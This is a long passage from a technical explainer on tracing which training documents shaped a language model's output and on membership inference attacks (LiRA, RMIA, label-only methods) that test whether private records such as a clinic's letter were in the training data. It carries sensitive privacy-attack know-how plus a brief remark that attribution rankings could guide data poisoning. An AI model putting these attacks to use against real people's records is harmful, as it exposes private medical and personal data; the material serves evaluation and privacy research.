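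Even with these shortcuts, the work is slow. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed the main methods on 5,000 short documents and 200 queries. The job that ran EK-FAC and two simpler scores took 39 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and TRAK took under three hours. BM25, the keyword search formula that OLMoTrace uses, took six seconds on an ordinary processor. At the EK-FAC job's rate, scoring the 3.15 billion documents in the Olmo 3 mix would take about 24 million hours.

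### Following the training run

All these shortcuts use only the finished model. Other methods follow the training run using saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The simplest, TracIn, measures how similar the document's gradient is to the query's at each checkpoint, then adds up these similarities, weighting each by the size of the training steps around that checkpoint.

A more exact approach asks what would have happened if the letter had been missing from a single training step. Training nudges the weights against the letter's gradient at that step, and every later step carries the nudge forward, shrinking it in some directions and preserving it in others:

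$$\text{effect}\approx\eta_{s}\,\nabla\text{loss}(q;\theta_T)^{\top}\Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\Big]\nabla\text{loss}(z;\theta_{s})$$

Here *s* is the step that used the letter, *T* is the end of the run, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves the nudge unchanged. At step *t*, *ηₜ* is the learning rate (the size of the adjustment) and *Hₜ* is the Hessian.

Calculating that product for every step takes a lot of computation, so SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. For a direction with curvature *μ*, a segment of *Δ* steps then multiplies the letter's gradient by (1 − (1 − *ημ*)^*Δ*)/*μ*. In steep directions this is close to 1/*μ*, as in the influence function. In flat ones it is close to *ηΔ*, so the effect depends on how long training went on, and the method doesn't need a finished run. MAGIC avoids the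 approximations by differentiating through the whole actual run, but each query needs its own pass back through training. Sindlinger and colleagues tested neither method because both scale poorly to many queries.

Following the run helps only if the formula matches how the developer trained the model. The formula above assumes plain gradient descent, but nearly all modern models use an optimizer called AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts each weight at its own rate. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for AdamW and compares both formulas' estimates with the actual effect of removing an example, measured by replaying runs with that example missing from one step. For GPT-2 at the highest learning rate tested, the AdamW version raised the rank correlation with the actual effect from 0.37 to 0.73.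 For a Llama model with about a billion weights, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.28, but it reached 0.67 when the learning rate was twelve times lower. The error also grew with the number of training steps after the example, so documents from early in a long run are probably the hardest to score.

### Checking scores by retraining

In a very small model, researchers can remove one example and retrain to check its score, but in a larger one, random variation between training runs would hide the effect. A common alternative is to train models on many random subsets of the data, perhaps each containing half the examples, and measure each model's loss on the query. The attribution scores of the examples in a subset are added up to predict how its model will do, and a higher total should mean a lower loss. The rank correlation between predictions and results, known as the linear datamodeling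 score, is 1 if the scores order the models perfectly and about 0 if they are useless.

Leaving out half the data has a large enough effect to measure. But the test measures the combined effect of many examples, so a method can do well on it and still rank the wrong document first. The test also requires dozens of training runs, which rules out large models.

Another way to test a method is to remove the documents it ranks highest, retrain once, and see whether the model gets worse at the query. Removing the documents a good method picks should hurt performance more than removing the same number picked by a bad one.

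### Fifty documents for one fact

Yu and colleagues built a test called CATT to find out when attribution methods fail by changing one property of the data at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on facts that don't exist anywhere else. In the main task, each of 50 invented functions always returns the same invented symbol. A language model wrote the training documents in seven styles, such as tutorials and cheat sheets, and the questions used wording that no document contained.

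If *N* documents state a fact, a method's recall is the share of them among its top *N*. A random ranking would score 0.02.

| Documents per fact | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, less compression | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
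| Gradient similarity | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRAK collapses partly because it compresses gradients so heavily. The standard version keeps 4,000 numbers per gradient, and a version that keeps about 127,000 still found half the documents at the right-hand end of the table. The model also read each document fewer times as the number of documents per fact rose, because Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps roughly constant. It read each document 200 times when there was one per fact and only four times when there were fifty. Some of the decline may come from each document having a weaker effect on the model.

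The team then added one decoy for every document, a single line that copied the question's wording and ended in the same answer but was about a different function. Average recall fell to 0.06 for EK-FAC and to zero for both versions of TRAK, while BM25's was still 0.96. In another task, where the model had to learn rules for sorting objects into two queues, no gradient-based method scored above 0.32 at any number of documents.

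### Dilution and its repair

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to how these methods score a document. A document's gradient is the average of the gradients at its tokens, but only a few tokens state the fact, and the rest add noise. If the clinic's letter runs to 500 tokens and a dozen of them describe the hives, the other 488 can easily determine its score.

The loss makes this worse. For a token that the model predicts with probability *p*, the ordinary loss and the negative log-odds, −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), have gradients that point the same way but differ in size:

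$$\nabla\text{loss}=(1-p)\,\nabla\big(\text{negative log-odds}\big)$$

The better a model has learned from a sentence, the less that sentence contributes to a gradient-based influence score. If the model predicts the crucial token of a fact with a probability of 0.99, the ordinary loss multiplies that token's gradient by 0.01. If it predicts an arbitrary number elsewhere in the document with a probability of 0.1, the loss multiplies that number's gradient by 0.9.

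The fix is to use the negative log-odds as the loss and to average only the ten highest token scores in each document. In one experiment with decoys, gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised this to 0.30, changing the loss alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods and all three settings, the two changes together added 35 to 72 percentage points.

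TrackStar still had a recall of only 0.13 with decoys, although Yu and colleagues ran it without the adjustment for directions that queries share. On the sorting rules, the best gradient-based method reached only 0.55. The choice of ten tokens is also arbitrary, and an investigator without known answers cannot tune it.

A retraining test gives better evidence that the new loss finds documents the model depended on. Using an older collection of real facts, Yu and colleagues retrained the model without the top-ranked documents. For TRAK, accuracy fell by 8% with the usual scores and by 40% with the log-odds loss. For EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30% with the usual scores to 46% with both the log-odds loss and token selection. Most of the improvement came from the loss, and selecting tokens changed the drop by at most six points in either direction.

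### Models trained without a fact or a grammatical pattern

CATT uses fine-tuning on a few thousand documents at most. Sindlinger and colleagues tested pretraining by training GPT-2-style models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, removed every sentence that had it, and trained one model on the full corpus and another on what was left. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, because the removed sentences had evidently made the difference there. A good attribution method should rank the removed sentences highly for these queries.

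Each query was a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Training sentences were ranked by their score for the correct version minus their score for the wrong one. The table gives the share of the largest model's top ten sentences that contained the pattern.

| Pattern | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
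| "I'm not playing anymore" | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?" | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

The second row is based on only 33 queries. BM25 found the sentences with "himself" and similar words every time, roughly matched K-FAC on the questions, and did worse on the other two patterns.

Facts were harder to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues tested relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, at most 35% of the top ten sentences named both halves of the fact. For a model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% did. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind and gradient similarity last. The reduced models still got most of the facts right, so only 52 facts could be tested in one corpus and 261 in the other.

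The misses were rarely random. For the grammatical patterns, many of the other top sentences contained part of the pattern, as "The boy hurt his knee" does. For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Scaling all gradients to the same length seems to favor such fragments, since one name makes up most of the text. But a sentence that mentions only Warsaw may have helped the model learn about Warsaw. The team removed many such sentences when it built the reduced corpora but scored them as misses, so the figures for facts are probably too pessimistic.

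The setup also made the task easier than it would be in practice, because it supplied a matching wrong answer to subtract. Outside an experiment, an investigator has only the answer itself. For "himself" and "anymore", the correct sentence alone wasn't enough to find the pattern.

### Why keyword search often wins

A document that states a fact usually contains the same rare names as a question about it, and BM25 gives extra weight to rare shared words. The function names in CATT are unique, so the task is close to ideal for BM25. Influence methods instead estimate how removing a document from training would change the output. As with the ten copies of the letter, even a perfect leave-one-out score would be close to zero for each of fifty documents that state the same fact.

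This explains only part of the difference, because BM25 can also beat influence estimates at finding text that affects the model. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) had small models write sentences, trained them for one extra step on the passages each method ranked highest, and measured how much the probability of the sentence changed. On Wikipedia text, BM25's top passage changed it by 159%, compared with 3.9% for TrackStar's and 1.6% for a random passage. TrackStar again lacked its adjustment for the queries.

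Berdoz and colleagues' own method trains two versions of the model, one slightly more likely to produce the generated sentence and one slightly less likely, and looks for the training passages whose loss differs most between them. On novels and other literary texts, where style matters more than names, the top 20 passages from this method changed the probability by 471%, compared with 104% for BM25. Retraining without the passages it chose also raised the loss more than retraining without those chosen by BM25 or TrackStar, but that test covered only four generated texts.

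BM25 also does worse than other methods at tracing facts in some tests. When Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France", the shared words canceled out, so BM25 was effectively searching for "France". It did much better when they used only the correct sentence.

### How far the methods agree

If several methods picked out the same documents, that would be somewhat reassuring. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, general-purpose text similarity models, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven open-weight models on five datasets each and had every method score 1,000 documents for each pairing of model and dataset.

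Methods of different types agreed very little. Gradient-based scores had a negligible rank correlation with scores from text similarity models. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same type. Across types, it passed 65% only between scores based on shared words and scores from text similarity models.

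Even within a type, one method can predict another's choices well without agreeing with it. Simple gradient similarity and a method that uses a Hessian each predicted the other's choices well, yet had almost no rank correlation on average. The predictor was fitted separately to each query and could learn that one method reverses the other's order.

Two ways of running the same method can also give different results. Sindlinger and colleagues ran EK-FAC with compressed gradients and with a different approximation that processes queries in batches. On a small sample of queries, the rank correlations between the batched version and the compressed versions ranged from 0.20 to 0.75. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone who wants to make a particular claim about a model's data could try several methods and report the one that supports it.

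### What a high score means

A high score means that, according to one approximation, the example pushed the model toward the output more than most of the other scored examples did. The example is therefore worth inspecting, but it may not state the fact, as the fragments about Buenos Aires show, and the model might have given the same answer without it.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where researchers used EK-FAC scores to find the documents behind a small model's toxic output. Dropping the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%, and dropping half reduced it by 33% but left the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Some documents had scored high because of common function words or a single odd token in harmless text. When the researchers instead penalized small clusters of toxic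 tokens during training, about 2% of the total, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. As in CATT, scoring whole documents hid the useful information, which was in a few tokens.

Matlin and colleagues also stress that an attribution score estimates the effect of only one kind of change to the training data. An estimate of what happens when a document is removed doesn't show what would happen if the developer used it twice or replaced it. Before claiming that a document or group of documents caused an output, an investigator should retrain at least a smaller model without it and check that the output changes by more than it does between two ordinary training runs. This matters most where money or blame depends on the result, for instance if developers pay writers according to their attribution scores. Attackers need less certainty because they can use the same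 rankings to choose which documents to poison, and try again if the attack fails.

A low score is weak evidence that a document didn't matter, since the document may be one of many copies, or the rest of its text may have diluted the effect of its crucial sentence. Even a high score doesn't show that the model trained on the document, because a score can be computed for any text from its gradient, including a clinic's private letter that was never in the training data.

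## How membership inference works

To find out whether the clinic's letter was in the training data, an investigator needs a membership inference test rather than an influence score. These tests look for small differences between a model's outputs on its training records and on other records. Researchers developed most of them on classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs or hospital records into a fixed set of classes, and later adapted them to language models.

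### The membership game

To compare attacks fairly, researchers treat membership inference as a game between an attacker and a challenger, who trains the model. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) defines the game roughly as follows.

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a large population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a new record from the same population.
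3. The attacker receives the record but not the result of the coin flip. The attacker can query the model and draw more records from the population.
4. The attacker guesses "member" or "non-member".

An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the time. Members and non-members have to come from the same population, because otherwise the attacker could win without learning anything from the model. If all the members were letters from 2023 and all the non-members were letters from 2026, the attacker could win by reading the dates. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how well any attacker can do in this kind of game.

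The game favors the attacker because the attacker has the complete record and half of all the records are members, which is seldom true outside an experiment.

### Why models leak

Training fits a model to its training records, and a model that does much better on those records than on new ones is overfitted. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed the connection between overfitting and the attack's success with shopping records, using a Google service to train models that sorted shoppers into types. With two types, the model correctly sorted 99.9% of its training records and 98.4% of new ones. Only 50.5% of the records that the attack flagged were members of the training set, hardly better than guessing. With 100 types, accuracy on new records fell to 65.9%, and 93.5% of the flagged records were members. Overfitting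 may not explain the whole difference, because a model with 100 types also returns 100 probabilities for the attacker to study.

The average gap between training records and new ones is only a rough guide to how vulnerable a model is to membership inference. Carlini and colleagues trained many classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that one was 100 times more vulnerable than another with the same gap.

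Unusual records are the easiest to identify as training data. Removing one of thousands of similar appointment letters from a training set changes the model little, but a letter about a rare reaction has no similar letters to make up for its absence. To test this, Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 photographs with random, mostly wrong labels to the 50,000 in a training set. They then compared each photograph's scores from models that had trained on it with its scores from models that hadn't. The two sets of scores nearly coincided for ordinary photographs but were much further apart for the mislabeled ones, because a model is unlikely to label a picture of a frog as a truck unless it trained on that mistake.

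Repeating training data also increases leakage. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model for one pass over a dataset and another for two passes over half of it, so both processed the same amount of text. The same attack had an AUC of 0.620 on the first model and 0.744 on the second.

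### The loss threshold

The simplest attack computes the model's loss on a record and predicts that the record was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold. For a classifier, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class.

Carlini and colleagues found that this attack guessed correctly 60% of the time on a CIFAR-10 model. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where the attack should be most certain of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was always right that they were non-members. The attack is therefore good at ruling out membership but almost useless for establishing it, because a very low loss usually just means that the picture is easy, as it does with predictable text.

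### Learning from models with known data

Shokri and colleagues introduced the idea behind most of the stronger attacks. An attacker who can't see the target's training data can train similar models on known data and study how their outputs differ between members and non-members. Shokri and colleagues called these similar models shadow models, and later work often calls them reference models.

The attacker trains several reference models, then queries each one with records it trained on and records it didn't, and labels the outputs "in" or "out". The attacker then trains another classifier, the attack model, on these labeled outputs. Finally, the attacker uses the attack model to classify the target's output on the record in question.

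The best-known test used hospital discharge records from Texas, which include injuries, diagnoses, age and length of stay. Shokri and colleagues had Google's service train a model on 10,000 of these records to predict which of 100 procedures a patient had undergone. The model predicted the procedure correctly for 66% of its training records and 51% of new ones. The attack used ten reference models and was tested on equal numbers of members and non-members. About 66% of the records it flagged were members, but for more than 20 of the procedures the figure was over 85%.

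The attacker may not need real records to train the reference models. Shokri and colleagues also made artificial shopping records by starting from random ones, changing a few entries at a time and keeping the changes that made the target more confident, which took about 156 queries per record. Precision, the share of flagged records that are members, fell only from 93.5% to 89.6%, but the attack found about half of the members instead of nearly all. For a few rare types of shopper, precision was below 10%.

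The attack model still has an important weakness. It learns what outputs on members of a class typically look like, but it doesn't learn what the target would output on a particular record if it hadn't trained on that record.

### LiRA: comparing a record with itself

The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, corrects this by giving each record its own standard of comparison.

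1. The attacker trains many reference models on random halves of a pool of records, so that each record is in the training data of half the models.
2. For the record in question, the attacker collects the scores from the models that trained on it and, separately, from those that didn't.
3. The attacker fits a bell curve to each group, which requires only its average and its spread.
4. The attacker gets the target model's score for the record and divides the height of the "in" curve at that score by the height of the "out" curve.

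If the two curves have the same spread *σ* and averages *μ*<sub>in</sub> and *μ*<sub>out</sub>, the ratio for an observed loss *ℓ* is:

$$\Lambda=\exp\left(\frac{(\ell-\mu_{\text{out}})^2-(\ell-\mu_{\text{in}})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Suppose the clinic's letter has an average loss of 2.0 in reference models that trained on it and 2.5 in those that didn't, with a spread of 0.2 in both groups. The target model's loss on the letter is 2.1. The exponent is (0.16 − 0.01)/0.08 = 1.875, so the ratio is about 6.5, which means a loss of 2.1 is about 6.5 times as likely if the target trained on the letter as if it didn't.

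A paragraph of legal boilerplate from the foot of the clinic's letters has an average loss of 0.55 in models that trained on it and 0.60 in models that didn't, again with a spread of 0.2. The target's loss is 0.60, so the likelihood ratio is 0.97, which is almost no evidence either way. A test that flagged any text with a loss below 1.0 as training data would have flagged the boilerplate and missed the letter.

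For classifiers, LiRA uses the log-odds of the correct class because their distribution is much closer to a bell curve than that of the loss. Hayes and colleagues used the loss instead when they ran LiRA on language models, and the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 in ordinary training conditions.

Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA and earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The third attack in the table sets a separate loss threshold for each record, halfway between that record's two averages.

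| Attack | Correct guesses, CIFAR-10 | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | The same, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Threshold for each record | 56.3% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

The attacks make similar numbers of correct guesses, with the third making the fewest. But at a low false positive rate, LiRA finds 28 times as many CIFAR-10 members as the method of Shokri and colleagues. Some of LiRA's advantage comes from querying the model with shifted and mirrored copies of each picture, because the model was also trained on such copies. Without them, LiRA's true positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 5.6%.

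The disadvantage is that the attack requires training many reference models. These results took 256, which is about a day of training at six minutes each for models of small photographs, but nobody could afford to train a large language model 256 times. The attacker also has to know the record in advance, because half of the models must train on it. An offline version uses only models that didn't train on the record and measures how unusual the target's score would be for a non-member. In the example, a loss of 2.1 is two spreads below the "out" average of 2.5, and only about 2.3% of non-members would score that low.

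Carlini and colleagues reported that the offline version found at most a fifth fewer members than the full version at a false positive rate of 0.1%. But *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023), using the original code, reported an AUC of only 0.55 on CIFAR-10 for the offline version with 127 reference models, compared with 0.72 for the full version with 254.

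### RMIA: comparing a record with others

Zarifzadeh and colleagues wanted an attack that works with very few reference models. Their method, RMIA, first measures how much more probable the record is under the target model than under the reference models on average. It then makes the same comparison for many random records *z* from the population. The score of record *x* is the share of these that it beats:

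$$\text{score}(x)=\Pr_z\left(\frac{p(x)/\bar p(x)}{p(z)/\bar p(z)}\ge\gamma\right)$$

Here *p* is the probability under the target model, *p̄* is the average probability under the reference models, and *γ* sets the margin by which *x* must win.

Suppose the target model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct class of a hospital record, and the reference models assign it 0.6 on average, so the ratio is 1.5. With *γ* set to 1, the record's score is 0.97 if 970 of 1,000 random records have a lower ratio. At that setting, a threshold of 0.95 should wrongly flag about 5% of non-members, and a threshold of 0.99 about 1%. This record would be flagged as a member at 0.95 but not at 0.99. Comparing it with the other records shows whether a ratio of 1.5 is unusual, which LiRA would need many reference models to determine.

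With a single reference model on CIFAR-10, Zarifzadeh and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.69 for RMIA and 0.53 for offline LiRA. With 254 reference models and the full versions of both attacks, both had an AUC of about 0.72, though RMIA found somewhat more members at very low false positive rates.

Researchers still disagree about whether LiRA or RMIA is stronger when the attacker has many reference models. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier comparisons that RMIA doesn't beat LiRA when the attacker has more than 128 reference models. Hayes and colleagues tried both attacks on language models and chose LiRA because it worked better. RMIA seems clearly preferable for an attacker who has only one or two reference models.

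LiRA was still the usual benchmark in September 2026, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026). *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026), from the same month, presents an attack that combines a likelihood ratio like LiRA's with a comparison against the wider population. At low false positive rates, the attack improves the true positive rate by more than 25% over strong earlier attacks.

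### When the attacker sees only labels or text

All these attacks need the model's probabilities. If a classifier returns only its chosen label, an attacker can still guess that every correctly classified record is a member. This attack's accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between the model's accuracy on training records and on new ones, so it works only on overfitted models.

Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, repeatedly made slight changes to a record and checked how often the model's label changed. A member's label tends to survive larger changes than a non-member's, so the label's stability can replace the missing confidence score. On a model trained on Texas hospital records, the simple guess was right 73.9% of the time. Testing altered records raised this to 80.3%, close to the 84.0% of an attack that used confidence scores, but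 required 10,000 queries. *OSLO* (2024) points out that label-only attacks typically need many queries and find few members at low false positive rates.

Altering the input works less well on pretrained language models. In *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tried swapping, replacing and back-translating words, and did no better than guessing. They suggest that the model has processed each text too few times for such crude changes to reveal whether it was trained on that text.

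PETAL estimates a text's loss from the words the model writes. It gives the model the beginning of the text, records the next word the model writes and measures how close in meaning that word is to the real one. If the model writes "rash" where the real word is "hives", the real word likely had a fairly high probability, but if the model writes "Tuesday", it likely didn't. PETAL repeats this comparison for every token. It learns how to convert closeness into probability from an open model, whose probabilities are visible, and then applies a loss threshold to the result. Because it only estimates the loss, PETAL can at best match the loss-threshold attack, and it has the same trouble with easy texts.

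### The base-rate problem

Suppose an investigator has 100,000 letters, of which 100 were in a model's training data, and a test with a true positive rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 1%. The test flags 20 of the 100 members and 999 of the 99,900 non-members. Only about 2% of the flagged letters are members, although the test flags members at 20 times the rate of non-members.

In general, if a share *π* of the candidates are members, precision is:

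$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

When one candidate in a thousand is a member, the true positive rate (TPR) must be 999 times the false positive rate (FPR) for half of the flags to be correct. A test that finds 20% of members would need a false positive rate of 0.02% to reach that level, and about 0.001% for 95% of its flags to be correct. Researchers therefore now judge attacks at very low false positive rates. On CIFAR-10, LiRA found 2.2% of members at a false positive rate of 0.001%. With the same rates on the 100,000 letters, a test would flag about two members and one non-member.

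The same problem applies to the ratio of 6.5 for the letter in the LiRA example. If the letter had a 50% chance of being a member before the test, the chance is now 87%. If it had a 0.1% chance, the chance is now 0.6%.

Early papers mostly tested attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) criticizes the field for drawing conclusions about real risk from such tests. Some researchers, including Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), had already proposed measuring precision on pools with few members.

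Looking at low false positive rates also helps because overall accuracy can hide differences in privacy risk. Carlini and colleagues imagine one attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and flips a coin for the rest, and another that is right 50.05% of the time for everybody. Both make the same number of correct guesses on average, but only the first reliably exposes anyone.

The attacker also has to choose the threshold without knowing which records the target was trained on. Many published tests set the threshold using the target's own training records, which a real attacker doesn't have. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues instead set it from the reference models when they attacked CIFAR-10 models trained with standard precautions against overfitting. They aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001% and got 0.033% on average, with large variation between target models. Precision averaged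 91% when 10% of the candidates were members and 67% when 1% were. The records flagged at the strictest thresholds also changed a lot when the team repeated the training and the attack, although the ranking of records by vulnerability was more stable.

### What membership can reveal

The attacker already has the record, so learning that it was in the training data does harm only if this reveals something the record doesn't. Choquette-Choo and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how cancer patients will react to a drug from their body measurements. An attacker who learns that a person's measurements were in the training data also learns that the person is a cancer patient, which the measurements alone don't show. The same inference works for a model fine-tuned on a clinic's letters to cancer patients.

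Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, doubt that this happens much in practice. Their main argument is that if the training data covers only part of a population, the target can plausibly deny being in it, because another person could have the same measurements, and if it covers everybody, membership is no secret. They also reviewed 13 attacks on classifiers and found none that was both precise and computationally practical against an accurate model that wasn't overfitted. Of the 37 experiments with enough reported data to check for overfitting, 27 used models whose accuracy was more than ten percentage points higher on training records than on new ones.

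The criticism of the experiments is convincing, but the dilemma is a weaker argument than it seems. If a letter contains a name, a date and an appointment time, nobody can deny its membership by pointing to an identical letter elsewhere in the population. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer also require at least 95% precision, and much weaker evidence can hurt people. In the test where 1% of candidates were members, a flagged candidate had about a 67% chance of being one. An employer or a blackmailer might act on those odds, even though they wouldn't satisfy a court.

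### Related attacks

In user-level inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a developer trained on any of a person's records, and may not have the exact ones. Someone with other letters from the same patient could test them all and combine the results. If ten letters each provided independent evidence with a ratio of only 1.3 to 1, the combined ratio would be almost 14 to 1. In practice, letters from one person resemble one another, so the combined evidence would be weaker. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) addresses the related problem of inferring, from generated text alone, whether a model was trained on data about a particular entity. Most earlier attacks that rely only on generated text test for a single text.

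Attribute inference fills in a missing part of a record. An attacker who has the clinic's letter with the diagnosis blacked out could insert each likely diagnosis in turn and see which version looks most like training data. A correct result may only reflect general medical patterns that the model learned from other records. As Shokri and colleagues point out, a correlation that holds for a whole population lets an attacker make guesses about people whose data the developer never used. To show that the training data leaked, the attacker has to guess more accurately with this model than with a similar one that never trained on the letter.

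Source inference applies to federated learning, in which several participants train one model without pooling their data. In each round, every participant trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the changed weights to a central server, which averages them. Source inference tries to identify which participant supplied a record already known to be in the training data. Suppose the participants are three hospitals. If the server can see each hospital's weights before averaging, it can compute the record's loss under each copy. If the losses are 2.4, 2.5 and 1.9, the third hospital is the most likely source because its copy has the lowest loss. The test is harder if the hospitals hold very similar records, and someone who sees only the averaged model can't make this comparison. A record's source can be as sensitive as its membership, for instance if the third hospital treats only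 cancer.

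## How well membership inference works on language models

Membership inference works poorly on pretrained language models and often well on fine-tuned ones. Researchers took some time to establish this because many early evaluations compared old texts from the training data with newer texts from outside it, so a method could score well by detecting a text's age rather than whether the model had trained on it.

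### Why pretrained models are hard targets

A language model is usually trained on most of its corpus about once, so a typical document changes the weights in one training step out of many thousands, and later steps can undo much of that change. Hayes and colleagues found that texts from the end of a training run tended to be easier to identify than texts from the beginning.

Any remaining trace of membership is small compared with the ordinary differences between texts. In *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2024) point out that even a text from the training data can have a high loss, for instance because it switches between languages. Reference models would correct for this, but hardly anyone can afford to pretrain even one large model for the purpose. Somebody else's model gives inaccurate results as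 a reference because it differs from the target in design and training as well as in data.

Near-duplicates in the training data are another problem. If the data includes a letter the clinic sent to another patient, and nine in ten sentences are the same, the model will predict most of this patient's letter well even if the developer never trained on it.

### Scores that need no training

Most attacks on pretrained models use scores that take little compute and adjust the loss for how difficult the text is. A lower value on any of these scores suggests that the text was in the training data.

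The zlib score divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common compression program. Repetitive text compresses well, so it no longer gets a low score just for being repetitive.

The neighbor score makes small changes to the text, such as swapping a few words, and compares the loss on the original with the average loss on *m* altered copies:

$$\text{score}(x)=\text{loss}(x)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{loss}(\tilde x_j)$$

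If a model assigns a much higher probability to "came out in hives" than to "broke out in hives", it may have been trained on the first wording. This comparison can take hundreds of queries per text.

Min-K% averages the loss over only the *k*% of tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability, on the theory that an unfamiliar text will contain a few very unlikely tokens and a familiar one won't. Suppose a ten-token passage from the letter has eight easy tokens, with losses adding up to 3, and two rare ones. The rare tokens have losses of 3 and 4 if the model trained on the letter, and 5 and 6 if it didn't. The average loss is then 1.0 or 1.4, but the Min-20% score is 3.5 or 5.5. The gap is five times as large, although a score based on two tokens also varies more from one text to the next. A later version, Min-K%++, adjusts each token's loss for how uncertain the model was at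 that point.

Papers on such methods reported AUCs of around 0.8, which would be remarkable for a test that costs a few queries.

### Old members and new non-members

To test an attack, researchers need some texts they know the model trained on and others they know it didn't. When the corpus is secret, the obvious approach is to sort texts by date. The WikiMIA benchmark, introduced with Min-K%, treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onward as non-members.

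This breaks the membership game's rule that both groups must come from the same population, since an article that mentions a recent election has to be a non-member. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this by Das and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier on the words in each article and never queried the language model. The classifier found 94.7% of the members at a 5% false positive rate, far more than the best published attack on the same benchmark.

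The attacks may still have detected a weak trace of training along with a strong difference in dates. But the benchmark can't separate the two, so an AUC of 0.8 on it is not evidence of leakage.

### Attempts to repair the benchmarks

The next idea was to use models with public training data. The Pythia models were trained on most of the Pile, a public corpus whose creators had set aside a random part for testing. The test texts come from the same sources and dates as the training data, but many overlap heavily with it. The MIMIR benchmark therefore removes test texts that share too many word sequences with the training data.

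Removing non-members that overlap with members gets rid of non-members that are nearly identical to members, but it also leaves the remaining non-members more unusual than the members, which don't go through the same filter. According to Wang and colleagues, a classifier that uses only words can tell the two groups apart with an AUC of up to 0.86 on some of these splits. Removing duplicates from the whole corpus before dividing it would avoid the problem, but nobody can do that for a model that has already been trained.

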